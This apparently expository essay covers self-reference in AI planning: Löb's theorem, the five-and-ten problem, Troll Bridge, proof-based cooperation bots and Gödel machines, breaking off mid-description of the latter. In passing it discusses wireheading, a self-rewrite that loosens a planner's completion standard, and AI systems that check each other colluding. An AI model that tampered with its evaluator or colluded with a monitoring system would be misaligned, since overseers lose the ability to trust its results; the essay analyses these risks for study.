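# How an AI system can judge plans that include itself

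## When the system that judges a plan is part of the plan

An AI system that plans compares possible courses of action and picks one. To do this, it needs a model of what would happen under each plan and an evaluator, the part of the system that assigns each plan a score or a verdict. In the simplest setting, both are outside the situation that the plans describe. A chess program, for example, compares moves on a board where nothing represents the program. A system that plans about the world it runs in is part of what it plans about, so a plan can change its hardware, its code, its later decisions or its evaluator. Researchers in decision theory, mathematical logic and the theory of self-modifying programs have studied how ordinary planning methods fail when a system applies them to itself, and how those methods might be fixed.

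Suppose a delivery company gives a system 1,000 parcels and wants routes for them by evening. The system expects to need ten hours with its present planner. It has permission to edit its own code, and it has found a change to the planner that should take two hours to make, after which the routes should take five. By these estimates, changing the planner first would take seven hours in total, three fewer than using the present one.

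But the figures all describe the system itself. The ten-hour figure is a forecast of its own conduct, and will be wrong if the system returns to the rewrite after three hours and carries it out. The five-hour figure describes a planner that does not exist yet. If the rewrite changes the code that determines when a route is complete, the new planner may finish sooner only because its standard for completion is looser. The system also scores the plan it ends up rejecting, even though a program with exactly its code, in exactly this situation, never carries out that plan.

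### Agents outside and inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head and is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He may press a button to learn more about the game, but he never has to think about how he thinks. He can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

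Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI picks an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits the history so far and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program in bits, so simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic", meaning that the agent and its world are made of different stuff.

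Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so Alexei's assumptions fail for her. She has no separate function to give inputs to. Her action is part of the environment, and since only one action will happen, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is also smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of even one possible world. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy can also change herself, so she has to tell improvements from damage and make sure that her goals survive the change. Finally, she consists of parts, and a part can work against the whole. For example, a search she runs to solve a small problem may produce a process with its own aim.

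An agent in Emmy's position is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four complications as separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she consists of parts. An environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has clearly defined inputs and outputs.

In the delivery case the system can enter its own plan at four places:

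- Its present choice. The system has to work out what would follow from an action that it may be able to prove it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a problem of decision theory.
- Its successors. A successor is a later or rewritten version of an agent, or a new agent that it builds to carry on its goals. Their name for this area is robust delegation, and its peculiar difficulty is that the original agent decides what to build while the successor may be much the more intelligent of the two.
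- Its predictions. The model of the world has to fit inside the world and cover a system whose behaviour depends on the model. This belongs to what they call embedded world-models.
- Its evaluator. A plan may alter the part that does the scoring, and wireheading, in which a system raises its score by tampering with the evaluator, is the extreme case. It overlaps with their "subsystem alignment", the task of keeping an agent's parts from pursuing separate ends, and also with robust delegation, since a successor inherits some evaluator or other.

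A decision method is reflectively consistent if it does not recommend replacing itself when used to choose a decision method. A method that counts any benefit arriving today double and every later benefit at face value is not reflectively consistent. Suppose it will face a choice tomorrow between 6 units at once and 10 units a day later. Tomorrow it will score the options 12 and 10 and take the 6. Today both benefits lie in the future, so it scores them 6 and 10 and favours waiting. If the system uses this method today to pick the method for tomorrow's decision, it will therefore pick one without the doubling.

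A useless method can pass the test. For example, a method that gives every option the same score never recommends its own replacement. Failing the test matters more, because a system that can edit its own code then has a reason, by its own standards, to stop using the method.

### Proof and provability

The delivery system could require a proof that the new planner is at least as good as the old one before it adopts the rewrite. It would then have to reason about proofs, including the proofs that its successor will find. Logicians established the limits of such reasoning between 1931 and 1955. Many papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, cite one of these results, Löb's theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire, who explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when "an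 algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check it. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the natural numbers, is the usual example. A system is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", which logicians write as ⊥. It is sound if everything it proves is true. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

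Arithmetic can describe sentences and proofs once each has a code number. We can calculate whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code number m, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that even a modest system of arithmetic can represent any calculation. The language of arithmetic therefore contains a formula meaning "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code m". For a sentence P, □P stands for that formula applied to the code of P and is read as "P is provable".

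If a system proves P, that is a fact about the system, and anyone can establish it by producing the proof. □P is a sentence in the system's own language which states that the system proves P, and the system may or may not be able to prove that sentence.

Three rules connect the two levels:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □A. The proof of A has a code number, and the system can verify the calculation that confirms it.
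- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one can put them end to end and add B as the last line.
- Inner necessitation: the system proves □A → □□A. To show this, one carries out the argument for necessitation inside the system, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The list does not include □P → P, the principle that if P is provable, then P is true. Every instance of it holds for Peano arithmetic, because all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true of the natural numbers. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove most of these instances, for a reason that depends on self-reference.

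### How a program can refer to its own code

A program can reproduce its own complete text by storing a piece of text once and using it twice. This avoids storing a complete copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. This instruction does the same: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Following it produces the instruction itself. Programs that print their own source code this way are called quines, and the technique is called quining.

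The technique can do much more than make a program print itself. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) states the general result, Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. For any computable procedure that transforms programs into programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. If the procedure takes a program's code and builds a planner with that code stored as data, the theorem yields a planner that can reason about its own source code. The delivery system could therefore have access to its full code while it compares its two plans, so the difficulties that follow don't come from a lack of information about its code.

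Sentences can do what programs do. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula G(x) with one gap in it, there is a sentence ψ such that the system proves ψ ↔ G(code of ψ). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a short proof, which without its extra parameters runs as follows:

1. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of the sentence θ(code of θ), in which the formula's own code fills the gap. A program can compute e, so arithmetic can represent it.
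2. Let β(x) be the formula G(e(x)).
3. Let ψ be the sentence β(code of β). By the definition of β, ψ amounts to G(e(code of β)). But e(code of β) is the code of β(code of β), and that sentence is ψ.

Like the phrase in the English example, the formula β appears twice, once used and once mentioned.

### From Gödel to Löb

In 1931, Kurt Gödel used this construction with "x is not provable" as G(x). The resulting sentence is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and he showed that no consistent system of sufficient strength proves it. His second incompleteness theorem builds on this result to show that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise, then it cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥.

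A system's proof of its own consistency (¬□⊥) would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the theorem matters more for attempts to prove a strong system consistent from within a weaker one, because the weaker system cannot prove anything about the strong system that the strong system cannot prove about itself.

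In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin raised the opposite case, asking whether a sentence provably equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem. By Löb's theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic proves □P → P only if it already proves P (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, because one half of its equivalence is the implication □P → P.

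*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the proof to Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove anything, even that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then the conditional and its first half are both true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because the language of arithmetic cannot express "is true" for its own sentences. It can express "is provable", though, and most of the argument still works with that substitution.

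Suppose, then, that the system proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". The system can prove each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 4 by distribution.
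6. □ψ → □□ψ, by inner necessitation.
7. □ψ → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, the assumption.
9. □ψ → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any P, true or false. They show that if ψ is provable then so is P, which does not by itself prove P. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to go from "P is provable" to "P". If the system can make that step in general, without already having a proof of P, then P becomes a theorem.

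Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction, ⊥. Since "if A, then ⊥" is equivalent to "not A", the sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. If the system proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove its own consistency.

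The argument also gives the stronger result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it will never prove a given sentence, even 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose it proved that some sentence X is unprovable. It would then prove □X → X, since an implication with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem it would prove X, and by necessitation it would prove □X, contradicting the claim that X is unprovable.

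### What the theorem forbids and what it leaves open

Self-trust is an agent's reliance on conclusions or choices that it, or a successor, will reach by its own methods. Löb's theorem rules out one form of it, because a consistent system cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false and nobody knows it. If a system could prove the seemingly harmless statement that the conjecture is true *if* it is provable, then it could also prove the conjecture itself, which is false.

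A planner has trouble relying on proofs that it has not seen. When the delivery system has a proof of P, it can use P without any principle about its own reliability. But when it considers handing the job to a rewritten planner that will act on whatever it proves, it would need to infer "this route is acceptable" from "the new planner will have proved that this route is acceptable" without knowing which route. If both planners reason in the same formal system, Löb's theorem blocks that inference, and the resulting failure to approve the successor is known as the Löbian obstacle. Programming languages have a similar limit. The preprint *Löb's Theorem* concludes that if every program in a language halts and a version of the theorem holds for that language, nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself.

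The theorem does not show that the system is unreliable. Peano arithmetic can be sound without being able to prove it, and an observer outside the system may have excellent reasons to trust it. A stronger system can also prove that a weaker one is sound, or at least consistent. For example, if the standard axioms of set theory are sound, then adding an axiom that states their consistency produces another sound system. The new system proves that the original is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, and adding another such axiom produces a system with the same limitation. These proofs help only someone who already trusts the stronger system, and anyone who doubted the original axioms has at least as much reason to doubt the enlarged set. The theorem also does not directly cover trust based on something other than proof, such as a planner's record on earlier jobs.

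Limiting computing power does not generally remove the obstacle either. Critch proved a version of the theorem in which □ means "provable in at most a given number of characters". Suppose that a system proves a single statement covering every number k: if p(k) has a proof within the length limit f(k), then p(k) is true. If the limit grows fast enough with k, the system proves p(k) for every k beyond some threshold. For proof systems designed for easy checking, the limit should only need to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The obstacle does not apply to a single fixed limit, such as 1,000 characters, because a system with enough time can check every text within that limit to see whether any of them proves P. The theorem concerns claims that cover all lengths together, which a planner needs if it does not know in advance how long its successor will think.

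Critch mainly uses the result constructively. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof, shorter than some limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each seems to wait for the other until both searches run out and both defect. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted the wrong outcome at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

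If the limit on proof length is large enough, the two programs cooperate. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of p within the limit would cause FairBot to cooperate, which would make p true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove that if p is provable within the limit, then p is true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the system can then prove p itself, and both programs find that proof. The same reasoning applies to any conclusion that the system can show would come true if proved. The result is good for FairBot, but in the five-and-ten problem the same mechanism leads an agent that searches for proofs about its own action to take a five-dollar bill when it could have had ten dollars.

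## Scoring one's own next action

To choose an action, an agent normally calculates the expected utility of each available action (a number for how good the results would be on average) and takes the one with the highest. It therefore needs to know what would happen under every action, including the ones it rejects. This is difficult for an agent that can read its own code. A deterministic program returns exactly one output for given inputs, and a capable agent may work out its own output before it has finished comparing actions, in which case it must score actions it knows it will not take.

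Soares and Fallenstein call statements about such actions "counterpossibles", meaning counterfactuals whose "if" clause is logically impossible. The ordinary counterfactual "If it had rained, the parcels would have got wet" describes a possible world with different weather. But if the delivery system's code and inputs lead it to rewrite its planner, no possible world contains the same code with the same inputs and a different result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to build a decision theory that can handle counterpossibles, one using graphical models, which are diagrams of what depends on what, and the other using proof search. Proof search is easier to examine step by step because all the agent's reasons are proofs.

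### Dividing by zero

Many agents score an action by conditioning on it. They ask how likely each result is, given that they take the action. The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Suppose it has worked out that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then 0, and so is the probability that it takes the five and gains $5. The conditional probability of gaining $5 given that it takes the five is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no score for the five.

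This does no harm if the agent takes the ten. But if the agent is certain that it will take the five, the five scores 5 and the ten has no score. If the program then treats a missing score as 0, or leaves that action out of the comparison, the agent takes the five and its prediction comes true. A prediction that it would take the ten would also have come true, so the agent's accuracy about its own behaviour is no evidence that it chose well.

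In standard Bayesian theory, an agent that knows its own code and inputs cannot avoid this problem. The theory requires the agent to assign probability 1 to every logical truth, including what its program outputs on those inputs, so the agent already knows its action. Real agents cannot work out every logical truth, but they may still work out this one.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant analyse an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The problem consists of two programs, A() and U(), which can refer to each other's code through quining. A() is the agent's output, and U() is the payoff the universe returns.

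The universe program is simple. If A() = 10, it returns 10, and if A() = 5, it returns 5.

The agent program does the following:

1. For some fixed length of time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x > y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the proof search is long enough, the agent always returns 5, even though anyone who reads the universe program can see that taking the ten yields more. This is surprising because the agent takes the five only if it has a proof that the five yields more, and we would expect the search to find no such proof.

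Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the search to find.
2. The search then finds a proof with x > y, since 5 is greater than 0, and the agent returns 5.
3. Since A() = 5, the universe also returns 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false. In classical logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
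5. So P is true.

The argument uses only the code of the two programs, so it can also be formalized in the system. The system therefore proves that if P is provable within the search limit, then P is true. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P. The agent finds this proof and takes the five dollars.

The system never proves anything false. The agent does take the five, so P is true. The trouble comes from the second half of P, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", which is a spurious counterfactual. Such a statement about an action is formally valid but misleading, and it is true only because the agent does not take that action. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is also true and follows directly from the universe program. Both statements can be true only because A() is not 10.

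This suggests that an agent can detect the failure by checking whether it can prove two different payoffs for the same action. If so, it can also prove that it will not take that action. At least one of the payoffs reflects only that fact and gives no information about what the action would achieve.

The delivery system can fail in the same way. Suppose it can prove that the job takes ten hours with its old planner. It keeps that planner if it finds a proof that the job takes ten hours if it keeps the planner and twenty if it rewrites it. Otherwise it rewrites the planner. Finding such a proof would cause the system to keep the planner, and the claim about rewriting would then be true only because no rewrite happens. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the system keeps the planner and the job takes ten hours when it could have taken seven. An engineer who checks the proof finds no mistake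 in it. But the engineer could ask the system to prove that the job takes two minutes if it rewrites the planner, and given enough time the system could prove that too.

### Why a longer search does not help

With a short search, the agent finds no proof of P and takes the ten by default. If it searches longer, it finds the proof and takes the five, so extra computing power makes the result worse. Searching even further can't correct the error, because that would require a proof that P is false, and P is true.

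Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the result. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which an agent avoids an action because a misleading counterfactual makes it look bad, and so never gets the feedback that might have exposed the mistake.

They also admit to cheating slightly in their example, since the agent treats the two bills differently. It takes the five if it finds a certain kind of proof and the ten if it does not. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay and take whichever action that proof showed to pay more. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the correct payoffs follow from the universe program in very few steps.

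But this depends on the universe program being simple. Suppose we replace it with one that always returns the same payoffs as the original but is much harder to analyse. The honest proof becomes longer because it has to work through the new code, while the spurious proof hardly changes because its claim about the rejected bill comes from the agent's code. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof will then be spurious. Most environments an agent would plan about are harder to analyse than the original universe program, so preferring short proofs gives little protection.

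People have no trouble choosing between the five and the ten. Someone who knows they will take the ten may find it odd to imagine taking the five, and may even conclude that they would do so only if they were blind, but they still see that it would leave them worse off. The problem also looks easy to anyone who sets it as a puzzle, because they can try different agents in it and compare the payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this setup already divides the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, and that division is most of the task. The agent has to make the division from the inside, and it cannot observe what would happen if a different program stood in its place.

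They don't expect future AI systems to run into trouble by inferring their own actions. They think the example shows a gap in the theory of what it means for an action to have consequences, and that the gap remains even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum.

### Uncertainty about the hardware

One common reply is that no agent can be certain of its own action. Even if it knows its source code perfectly, its hardware can fail. Every action then has a probability above zero, so the agent never divides by zero.

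Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this is often not enough. First, the spurious proof may survive the uncertainty, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument within that 95%. Second, even when every conditional probability has a value, that value may be a bad guide to the action.

Their example is an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would do many other harmful things as well. Suppose that the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to an agent in working order, but that a damaged agent ends up with −100. Suppose also that the chance of such damage is one in a billion. Then:

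- the probability of going right is one in a billion;
- the probability of going right with damaged circuits is also one in a billion;
- the probability of damage, given that the agent goes right, is therefore 1.

The rarity of cosmic rays cancels out, and the right path scores −100. The agent goes left every time, so its belief that only a damaged agent would go right stays accurate. The score is a correct forecast of what an observer would see after a right turn, but it does not measure what the agent would gain by deciding to turn right.

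### Forced exploration

An agent can also learn what its actions do by trying them. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes a random action with some small probability ε. If it plays similar games often enough, it collects data on every action and can base its estimates on results instead of arguments about its own code. In the five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the ten and find that it gets $10.

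Learning from exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. If it knew that the current round was an ordinary one, it could treat exploration rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of its next one.

One drawback of exploration is that the agent sometimes does things it has good reason to avoid. Another is that it requires repeated trials. The delivery system could try two routes on different days with little harm, but if it randomly tried a rewrite of its own planner, the new planner might not be able to restore the old one.

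Scoring one's own next action can also give the wrong answer when everything goes to plan. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and either is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Suppose the job pays $100 a day and a theft brings in another $50. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent's records then show $150 for a day with a theft and $100 for a day without. But if the agent made theft its normal practice, the interviewer would detect this and not hire it, so it would earn nothing.

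The data accurately measure the effect of stealing, but only when it is *unpredictable*. In general, exploration gives misleading results when another part of the environment behaves like the agent or contains a good model of it, because that part responds to the agent's usual behaviour as well as its current action. A method that chooses a whole pattern of behaviour in advance, such as updateless decision theory, would take the interviewer's response into account.

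### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

The spurious proof works because the agent can prove that it won't take an action and then not take it. The chicken rule prevents this. Before the agent compares actions, it searches for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose we add this rule to the five-and-ten agent and again assume that P has a proof. P implies that the payoff is 0 if the agent takes the ten, but the universe program gives an easy proof that the payoff would be 10. The payoff can't be both, so the two proofs together show that the agent does not take the ten. If the rule's search is long enough to reach this conclusion, the agent takes the ten, and P is false. A proof of P would no longer make P true, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies. The same is true for every sentence that ranks the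 five above the ten, since each misstates at least one payoff.

If the formal system is sound, the agent never needs to act on the rule. A proof that the agent avoids some action would cause it to take that action, which would make the proof's conclusion false, and a sound system cannot prove anything false. The search therefore finds no such proof, and the agent compares its options as usual. The rule also prevents the agent from proving what it will choose before it chooses, which is a drawback for a planner that would benefit from preparing its next step while it is still comparing options.

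The rule is closely related to exploration. A probabilistic agent can follow it by taking any action it assigns probability 0. It can extend the rule to any action with a probability below ε, so that no action becomes too unlikely for the agent to get useful experience of it. If the agent then draws its randomness from an outside source instead of its own probabilities, the result is epsilon-exploration.

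### Troll Bridge

Demski has used a problem called Troll Bridge, whose results he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, to test these repairs. An agent wants to get across a river. It can use a bridge or take a worse route through the water. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system in which the agent finds its proofs, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

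- 10 if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is consistent;
- −10 if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent;
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so in fact the bridge is safe and crossing would pay 10.

Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, staying off the bridge if there is a tie. Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument:

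1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, it does so either because it has proved that it will not cross, or because it has proved that crossing leads to a payoff above 0.
3. In the first case, the system proves that the agent does not cross. But the agent does cross, and the system can verify this by going through the agent's program step by step. The system is therefore inconsistent.
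4. In the second case, the system proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. As before, it can also verify that the agent does, so it is inconsistent.
5. Either way the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, the system proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge leads to 0, so it stays off.

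An agent that acts only on proof is partly justified in refusing to cross. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove that its own system is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But this should leave it uncertain about the bridge, and instead it is sure that the bridge would explode. It reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. This is another spurious counterfactual, which the agent accepts even though it follows the rule meant to prevent them.

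In a probabilistic version of the problem, the agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, stays if it gives staying probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. An agent that weighed the risk might put a 1% chance on the bridge blowing up. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, far more than the 0 for staying.

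But the argument from Löb's theorem applies again. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It expected a utility of −10 from crossing, so it cannot have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the result is −10. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore scores crossing at −10, whatever odds it would otherwise have given. Even if the explosion lowered utility by only 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross and forgo a gain of 10.

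Random exploration does not help the agent if the troll also counts randomness as a bad reason to cross. The agent's random crossings all end in explosions, and the proof still holds for its deliberate ones. Demski claims, without giving a proof, that the same happens to an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Such an agent might cross safely for a long while, receiving 10 each time, and then stop once it found the proof against crossing.

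So the chicken rule blocks the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem but makes another kind of spurious proof possible. Without the rule, the original proofs return and can lead to bad choices in ordinary decisions that involve no troll.

### Is the agent wrong not to cross?

Some people who have discussed the problem think the agent's verdict is acceptable. In their version, the agent reasons that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it should not cross. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. One defender added that an agent that acts only on logical certainty does nothing wrong by staying put when it has none.

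Demski accepts much of this for the purely logical version, and finds the reasoning neither obviously mad nor obviously sane. He objects to using an observer's inference as a reason for the choice. He compares this to the reasoning of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queens, that a weak player would misplay the remaining moves, and that the move would therefore fail. A rule of thumb against risking the queen is sensible when the player can't calculate the result. But it makes no sense to call the move bad because bad play would follow it, when the only reason to expect bad play is that the move is bad.

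I think Demski's objection succeeds against the probabilistic agent, because that agent had a way to weigh the risk and the proof overrode it. Whether the objection succeeds against the agent that acts only on proof depends on whether it makes sense to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something one's own action can settle. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory say that it does.

The example is also artificial, as Demski acknowledges. A simple learning agent that explores at random but does no logical reasoning can cross the bridge if its initial estimate of crossing is high enough. The proof can also fail if the agent's code breaks ties differently, although one can usually adjust the troll to restore it. Demski uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals and doesn't claim that such situations are common.

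There are two obvious ways to get the agent across the bridge. It could decline to follow the harmful line of reasoning, as a sensible person might. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking very early, when its other judgements are still poor, and it would need a reliable way to tell harmful reasoning from useful reasoning. Alternatively, it could keep a high estimate for crossing even after proving that crossing leads to −10. Demski has come to favour something like this, arguing that an agent whose expectations follow every proof will always fail at the bridge. But the agent would then have to disregard some of what it has proved, and we would want to know which proofs to disregard.

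### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

The same reasoning can produce a good result. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. It cooperates with its own copy because a proof of cooperation would cause the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the same design under the name DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot(k) looks for proofs up to k symbols long.

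Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that, once k is above some threshold, the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" has a proof of at most k symbols. Both copies search proofs up to that length, so both find it and cooperate. The bounded form does not give the value of the threshold. The ordinary form of the theorem would not be enough here, because it sets no limit on the proof's length.

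DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so if the proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No such proof exists at any length for a program that always defects, so DupocBot defects against it too. A player who replaces its own DupocBot with a program that defects therefore gets defection in return, and has no reason to make the swap. An older program, CliqueBot, also cooperates with copies of itself, but it requires the opponent's text to match its own exactly, while DupocBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently.

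Critch's derivation assumed that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved, for Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions, that the work grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length, which is slow enough for the theorem to hold. They also checked their results in Lean, a programming language whose core program verifies each step of a proof. A reader therefore mainly has to trust the ten definitions on which the results rest, even though language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

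Their paper also contains a version of the five-and-ten failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". An earlier paper by Critch and two co-authors stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for a large enough k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. If DIMCID proved the sentence, it would defect, which would make the "if" clause false and the sentence true. The bounded theorem then implies that a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

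Its counterpart CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC acts on such a proof, it makes the "if" clause true, so the opponent does cooperate. Löb's theorem helps in one case and does damage in the other because a conditional about an action is a safe reason to take the action but an unsafe reason to reject it. Rejecting the action can be all that makes the conditional true. An agent that compares several plans can't entirely avoid relying on conditionals in this unsafe way, since it has to score the plans it rejects.

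Designers don't always want their programs to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation partly because some safety schemes have one AI system check another, and cooperation between those two systems would be collusion.

The method also has trouble with programs whose behaviour depends on a search that fails. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one particular program, CupodBot. Against DupocBot, its search for such a proof fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that this search, which covers all proofs of up to k symbols, fails. The shortest such proof may be longer than k symbols, even though the search does fail. Whether it is depends on an open problem about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction. Duclaux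 and colleagues paired twelve programs with one another and with themselves, and 9 of the 78 pairings remain undecided for this reason.

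## Approving a successor by proof

An agent that picks its actions by proof can choose its successor in the same way, rewriting its code only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general problem solver designed around this rule. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites.

### How a Gödel machine works

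The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, deals with the environment as well as it can. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for improvements to the code of both programs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the designer's knowledge of the environment, the rewards and costs, and the utility function. The costs include the time spent searching for proofs. The search works as follows:

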